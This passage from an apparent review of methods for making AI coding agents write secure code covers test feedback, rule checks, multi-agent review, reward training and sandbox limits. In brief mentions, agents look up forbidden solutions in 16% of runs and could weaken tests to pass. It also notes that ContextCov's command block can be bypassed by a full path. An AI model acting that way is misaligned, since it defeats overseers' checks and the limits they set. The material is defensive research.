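Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, found signs that functional tests can also do harm. They had 15 models write four kinds of network software through Claude Code, then attacked the programs. In one condition, the agent had one attempt and no tests. In another, it could run five to eight functional tests and fix any failures.

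The tests seem to have made MiniMax-2.5's HTTP programs easier to attack. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 25% without the tests to 42% with them, although every program passed its functional tests. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that the agent introduced weaknesses while repairing the code that rewrites request headers. The evidence is thin, because each condition had only 12 attacks and only two more succeeded with the tests than without them.

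The change was larger for Kimi-2.6 on software that reassembles network packets from fragments. With functional tests available, its three programs passed every test, but 22 of 25 attacks (88%) on them succeeded. Without tests, no more than 9% of attacks succeeded against any model's reassembly programs. In both conditions, the agent had a note with an instruction to reject overlapping fragments, yet none of the three programs written with tests checked for overlaps. When the agent also received the full security specification, only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded.

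This resembles the hypothesized pattern, in which code becomes insecure before it stops working, and feedback is a plausible cause. However, most models did not show this pattern. For each kind of software, adding the tests changed the median attack success rate by no more than two percentage points.

Asking a model what a program needs is also a poor substitute for testing the program with attacks. When asked which checks a DNS resolver should perform, 13 of 14 models included comparing the letter case of the reply with that of the query, which helps detect forged replies, but none of the 42 resolvers the models wrote did this. Adding a paragraph about the check to the specification cut the success rate of the attack it guards against from 100% to 34%, while a control attack stayed at 24%. When an attack test exposes a missing safeguard, it is therefore worth trying to add the requirement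 to the specification and generate the code again.

### Turning project rules into executable checks

Many projects already have written rules that an agent may ignore. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, turns those rules into checks:

1. The system splits the project's instruction file into separate rules and keeps their headings, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't apply to the whole project.
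2. A language model rewrites each rule as a self-contained statement.
3. A coding agent writes a Python check for each rule about commands, source code or project structure. For design principles that code can't check, it writes instructions for a reviewing model, which can only issue warnings.
4. While the agent works, the checks block forbidden commands and report violations in the code. The agent has up to five rounds to correct them.

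For the upload project, the rule "Never build a path from the client's filename" might produce this check:

```python
for node in ast.walk(tree):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Attribute) and node.attr == "filename":
        report(node.lineno, "Do not use the client's filename")
```

It catches the six-line endpoint, but it also flags the secure version, which reads `f.filename` only to get the extension. ContextCov is designed to interpret ambiguous rules strictly, so it will sometimes block harmless code. In a manual review of 384 alarms, 83% were real violations.

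On the 300 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 fixed 57.3% with ContextCov and 53.0% without it (p = 0.031). It fixed 22 tasks only with ContextCov and nine only without it. When a review by a language model replaced the executable checks, GPT-5.2 fixed 52.3%. The average run took 422 seconds with ContextCov, compared with 328 without any feedback.

The improvement in following the rules is less certain. With ContextCov, 88.3% of the final patches had no violations, compared with 67.0% without it, but the same checks produced both the feedback and these scores. When a language model judged the final patches against the instruction files, it found 30.1% free of violations with ContextCov and 29.2% without.

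Sharma did not test whether the checks make code harder to exploit. The checks can enforce only written rules, and Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that few instruction files cover security. ContextCov is designed to catch an agent's mistakes, not to contain an attacker. It blocks a command by placing a wrapper ahead of the real program in the shell's search path, so calling the program by its full path would probably bypass the block.

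### Writing the tests before the code

SecGent, by Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, creates its own functional and security tests:

1. A language model imagines an insecure version of the requested program and uses it to find five likely weaknesses in the CWE catalogue.
2. A testing agent writes one functional test and one security test. The system checks their format and then freezes them.
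3. A coding agent writes the program. It sees the five weaknesses but not the tests.
4. If a test fails, the coding agent receives the error and proposes a repair, up to twice.
5. The system keeps a repair only if the program now passes a test it had failed and still passes every test it had passed.

Freezing the tests prevents an agent from weakening a test so that its code passes. Step 5 guards against repairs that gain functionality by giving up security, at least for the attack that the security test covers.

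The table shows results on the 119 short tasks of CWEval, with the secure shares calculated from the other two columns:

| Model and method | Functional | Secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models, request only | 73.0% | 51.7% | 71% |
| Four open models, SecGent | 79.6% | 71.6% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, request only | 84.7% | 81.2% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, SecGent | 92.8% | 92.1% | 99% |

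Most of this gain came before any repair. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached a secure pass rate of 89.4% with only the list of weaknesses and SecGent's coding prompt, so test feedback added just 2.7 percentage points. The repairs also mainly fixed functionality. Across the five models, 71 repairs made a failing program both working and secure, and 66 of those programs had not worked before.

Another 11 of the repairs damaged programs that had been working and secure, usually because a generated test was wrong. One task asked for the output of `ls -l` in a given directory. The test required the output to include the directory's own name, which `ls -l` doesn't print, so the agent added a fake line containing it. Freezing a bad test forces every later repair to satisfy it, so someone should first run the tests on a known good program, if one exists.

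One security test also covers only one weakness. For the upload endpoint, the testing agent might choose path traversal and leave ownership untested. SecGent already needs up to nine model calls per program: four to find weaknesses, two to write tests, and three to write and repair the code.

Al Mamun and Uddin also compared SecGent with Claude Code on 48 of the tasks, using the same model. Adding a general security instruction raised Claude Code's secure pass rate from 86.7% to 87.9% but lowered its functional pass rate from 94.2% to 88.8%. SecGent reached 93.3% on both. Its lead in secure pass rate over Claude Code with the instruction amounts to fewer than three of the 48 tasks. The tasks were also short functions, so the comparison doesn't establish whether SecGent works in a large project.

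### Dividing the work among several agents

*MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates functionality from security. A planner describes what the program must do, and a coder writes a draft. A security advisor studies the plan and draft, looks up published security standards, and writes security guidelines for the task. The coder then writes the final program, and a reviewer checks it against the functional request and the guidelines, with up to two rounds of revision.

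For the upload endpoint, the advisor might write "generate the filename on the server", which gives the reviewer a specific item to check. The reviewer in the path-handling failure that Bai and colleagues describe had no such item.

MACGen raised the secure pass rate on BaxBench for all four models:

| Model | Functional, request only → MACGen | Secure, request only → MACGen | Secure share of working code |
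|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6% → 29.6% | 10.8% → 21.9% | 39% → 74% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% → 49.7% | 21.2% → 31.1% | 46% → 63% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.2% → 62.5% | 35.7% → 51.5% | 79% → 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.2% → 79.3% | 42.4% → 61.2% | 73% → 77% |

For the two older models, most of the improvement with MACGen was in security. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, 84% to 89% of the gain came from more programs working, based on the logarithmic split. Planning and review may still be worthwhile, but these results are weak evidence that MACGen makes newer models much more likely to include safeguards.

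Each agent receives only the documents it needs, such as the plan or the guidelines. Yu, Lee and colleagues also tested a version in which every agent saw the full record of the earlier agents' work. GPT-4o's secure pass rate on BaxBench was 8.7 points lower with the full record. The drop is consistent with harm from a crowded context, but the record could also have drawn agents away from their own roles. In a rival system where agents shared a conversation, an agent responsible for functionality read the security comments, started commenting on security too, and missed an error that broke the program.

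The security advisor can also make code too strict. On CWEval with GPT-4o, adding only the advisor raised the secure pass rate from 50.4% to 66.4% but lowered the functional pass rate from 80.7% to 74.0%. Adding the planner and reviewer as well raised these rates to 70.6% and 79.8%, respectively. Processing 25 Python tasks with GPT-4o cost $0.91 and took about 28 seconds per task. MACGen runs no attacks, so its reviewer can approve a guard that looks right but fails.

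### Training models to write secure code

Training could reduce the number of mistakes that later checks have to catch, but it needs a signal that separates secure code from code that merely works. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, used these rewards:

| Result of an attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code change | −1 |
| A change that can't be applied | −0.75 |
| Fails both functional and security tests | −0.5 |
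| Passes only the functional tests | 0.5 |
| Passes both | 1 |

The model attempts each task eight times. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the other seven:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose that, of eight attempts, three fail, four work but are exploitable, and one is secure. The mean reward is 0.19, and each exploitable attempt has an advantage of about +0.6, so training makes such code more likely. If seven attempts are exploitable and one is secure, the mean rises to 0.56, and the advantage is −0.4 for each exploitable attempt and +2.6 for the secure one. If all eight are exploitable, they all receive the same reward, so training skips the group.

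This method therefore needs tasks that the model sometimes solves securely. About 30% of attempts received the full reward when the model built web backends, but only 15% did when it added features to existing projects. For harder tasks, Wang, Peng and colleagues showed one copy of the model a hint about the weakness and trained a second copy, which did not see the hint, to make similar choices.

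The hint method improved results even on types of weakness absent from the training data. On 78 such tasks from SusVibes, it raised the secure pass rate of Qwen 3.5 35B from 7.7% to 19.2% and the functional pass rate from 20.5% to 38.5%. The share of working code that was also secure rose from 38% to 50%, so the security gain did not come only from producing more working code. Ordinary bug fixing improved by up to 4.1 points.

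Training only on secure solutions was less effective. In another experiment with 100 tasks, it raised the functional pass rate from 58.3% to 62.0% but lowered the secure pass rate from 13.3% to 9.3%. The changes are small, but they suggest that a model can learn the functional part of a secure example without learning the safeguard.

A poor security signal can leave a model with nothing to learn from. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) based 60% of its reward on functional tests and 40% on static analysis. In its pilot evaluation, static analysis raised no alarms, so the security part of the reward was the same for every program. With the basic formula, a program that failed every functional test would still have earned 0.4 for having no alarms.

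Tests tied to one fix, such as the Django test in SusVibes, can also mislead training by rejecting secure code. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generated tests that check whether an attack causes harm, regardless of how the code defends against it. These tests rejected 2.8% of secure solutions, compared with 16.7% for developers' own tests. Both kinds of test caught about 98% of vulnerable solutions.

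Better tests made less difference to the trained model. Training the small model Qwen3.5-4B on solutions selected by the generated tests raised its secure pass rate on SusVibes from 2.1% to 5.9%. Using the developers' tests instead raised it to 4.8%, only two tasks fewer than with the generated tests. The share of working code that was secure was also about the same, at 21% and 22%.

Some apparent security gains may come from learning a benchmark's format. To guard against this, *SecPI* (2026) first trained its models on 6,776 backend tasks in BaxBench's format, with only functional tests, and then used those models as the baseline for its security training.

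### Whether the gains survive changes to the prompt

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested three older methods under altered prompts. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model, while PromSec repeatedly rewrites the prompt to repair vulnerable code. The table shows the share of expected programs that unit tests found both working and secure:

| Method | Original prompt | Security comments reversed |
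|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| PromSec | 13.3% | 3.1% |

Reversed comments turn advice such as "validate inputs" into an instruction to disable validation, so they don't test the effect of harmless changes. A fairer test rewrote comments as casual questions, which lowered SVEN's security score by about 9 points and SafeCoder's by 2.7. However, these scores came from static analysis, which didn't check whether the code worked. The joint results in the table also have no untrained baseline, so they don't show how much security the training had added.

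Tessa and colleagues added dead code, which never runs, to PromSec's inputs only. PromSec's security score rose from 88% to between 91% and 98%, but this score again came from static analysis alone. In the joint test with the original prompts, 60% of PromSec's programs did not work, while one static analyser rated 98.5% of them secure. The higher score with dead code is therefore poor evidence of robustness.

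These experiments do not show whether the benefits of security training persist when harmless text or dead code is added. A tester could give trained and untrained versions of the same model identical tasks, with and without dead code, and run functional and exploit tests on every program. If the trained version's lead in the share of secure programs shrinks when dead code is present, the benefit of training is fragile.

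### Restrictions outside the model

A restriction outside the model works even if the agent left out the safeguard. For the upload endpoint, the server could run under an account that can read the application's code but write only to the upload folder, so an attempt to overwrite `app.py` would fail. Li, Huang and colleagues ran their generated programs under similar limits, with no network access, a read-only file system and a cap on memory. Such limits reduce the damage but do not fix the endpoint, because an attacker could still overwrite another user's picture by uploading a file with the same name.

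Framework defaults can remove a decision from the agent. This Flask code requires a login for every address unless a developer has listed it as public:

```python
@app.before_request
def require_login():
    if request.endpoint not in PUBLIC and not current_user.is_authenticated:
        abort(401)
```

A new endpoint is then protected even if the agent forgets `@login_required`. But the login page probably needs a stylesheet from Flask's `static` folder. If a developer adds `static` to `PUBLIC`, every picture in `static/uploads` becomes public again. Storing uploads outside `static` avoids this.

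A merge check tests the code before it joins the main project. It should run on a fresh copy outside the agent's workspace and take its tests from a branch that the agent can't change. The project can also require a person to approve changes to login code, permissions or the tests. During training, Wang, Zhao and colleagues similarly added the security tests only after the agent had finished and discarded its edits to any file the tests used.

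Their results also show that telling agents not to look up a solution is a weak substitute for removing access to it. Agents attempting SusVibes tasks with the project history and network available were told not to look up the original solution, but they looked it up in 16% of 5,174 runs.

### The upload endpoint, check by check

Suppose an agent submits the original six-line endpoint and the project has the following checks:

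- **Functional test:** upload `photo.png` as an ordinary user and download it again.
- **Project rules:** never use the client's filename in a path, and put `@login_required` on every route.
- **Attack tests:** send `../../app.py`, an `.html` file, a 6 MB picture and a request without a login, then try to open one user's picture as another user.
- **Outside restrictions:** let the server write only to the upload folder, require a login by default for every address including `static`, and refuse requests larger than 5 MB.

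| Problem in the code | Functional test | Project rules | Attack tests | Outside restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client chooses the filename | Missed | Caught | Caught | Damage limited |
| The endpoint accepts any file type | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| There is no size limit | Missed | Missed | Caught | Blocked |
| Visitors can upload without an account | Missed | Caught | Caught | Blocked |
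| Any user can open any picture | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Other accounts on the server can read the files | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The attack tests do well here because they were written by someone who already knew most of what was missing. A system that generates a single attack would leave several rows uncovered. Even the filename test needs a second filename, `../uploads-private/cv.png`, to catch the faulty text comparison.

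Every check misses the last problem, which is that `f.save(path)` on a typical Linux server creates a file that every account on the machine can read. Restricting the web server's own account doesn't stop other accounts from reading the file. The file-permission test from the section on benchmarks would catch the mistake, but only if someone thinks to add it.
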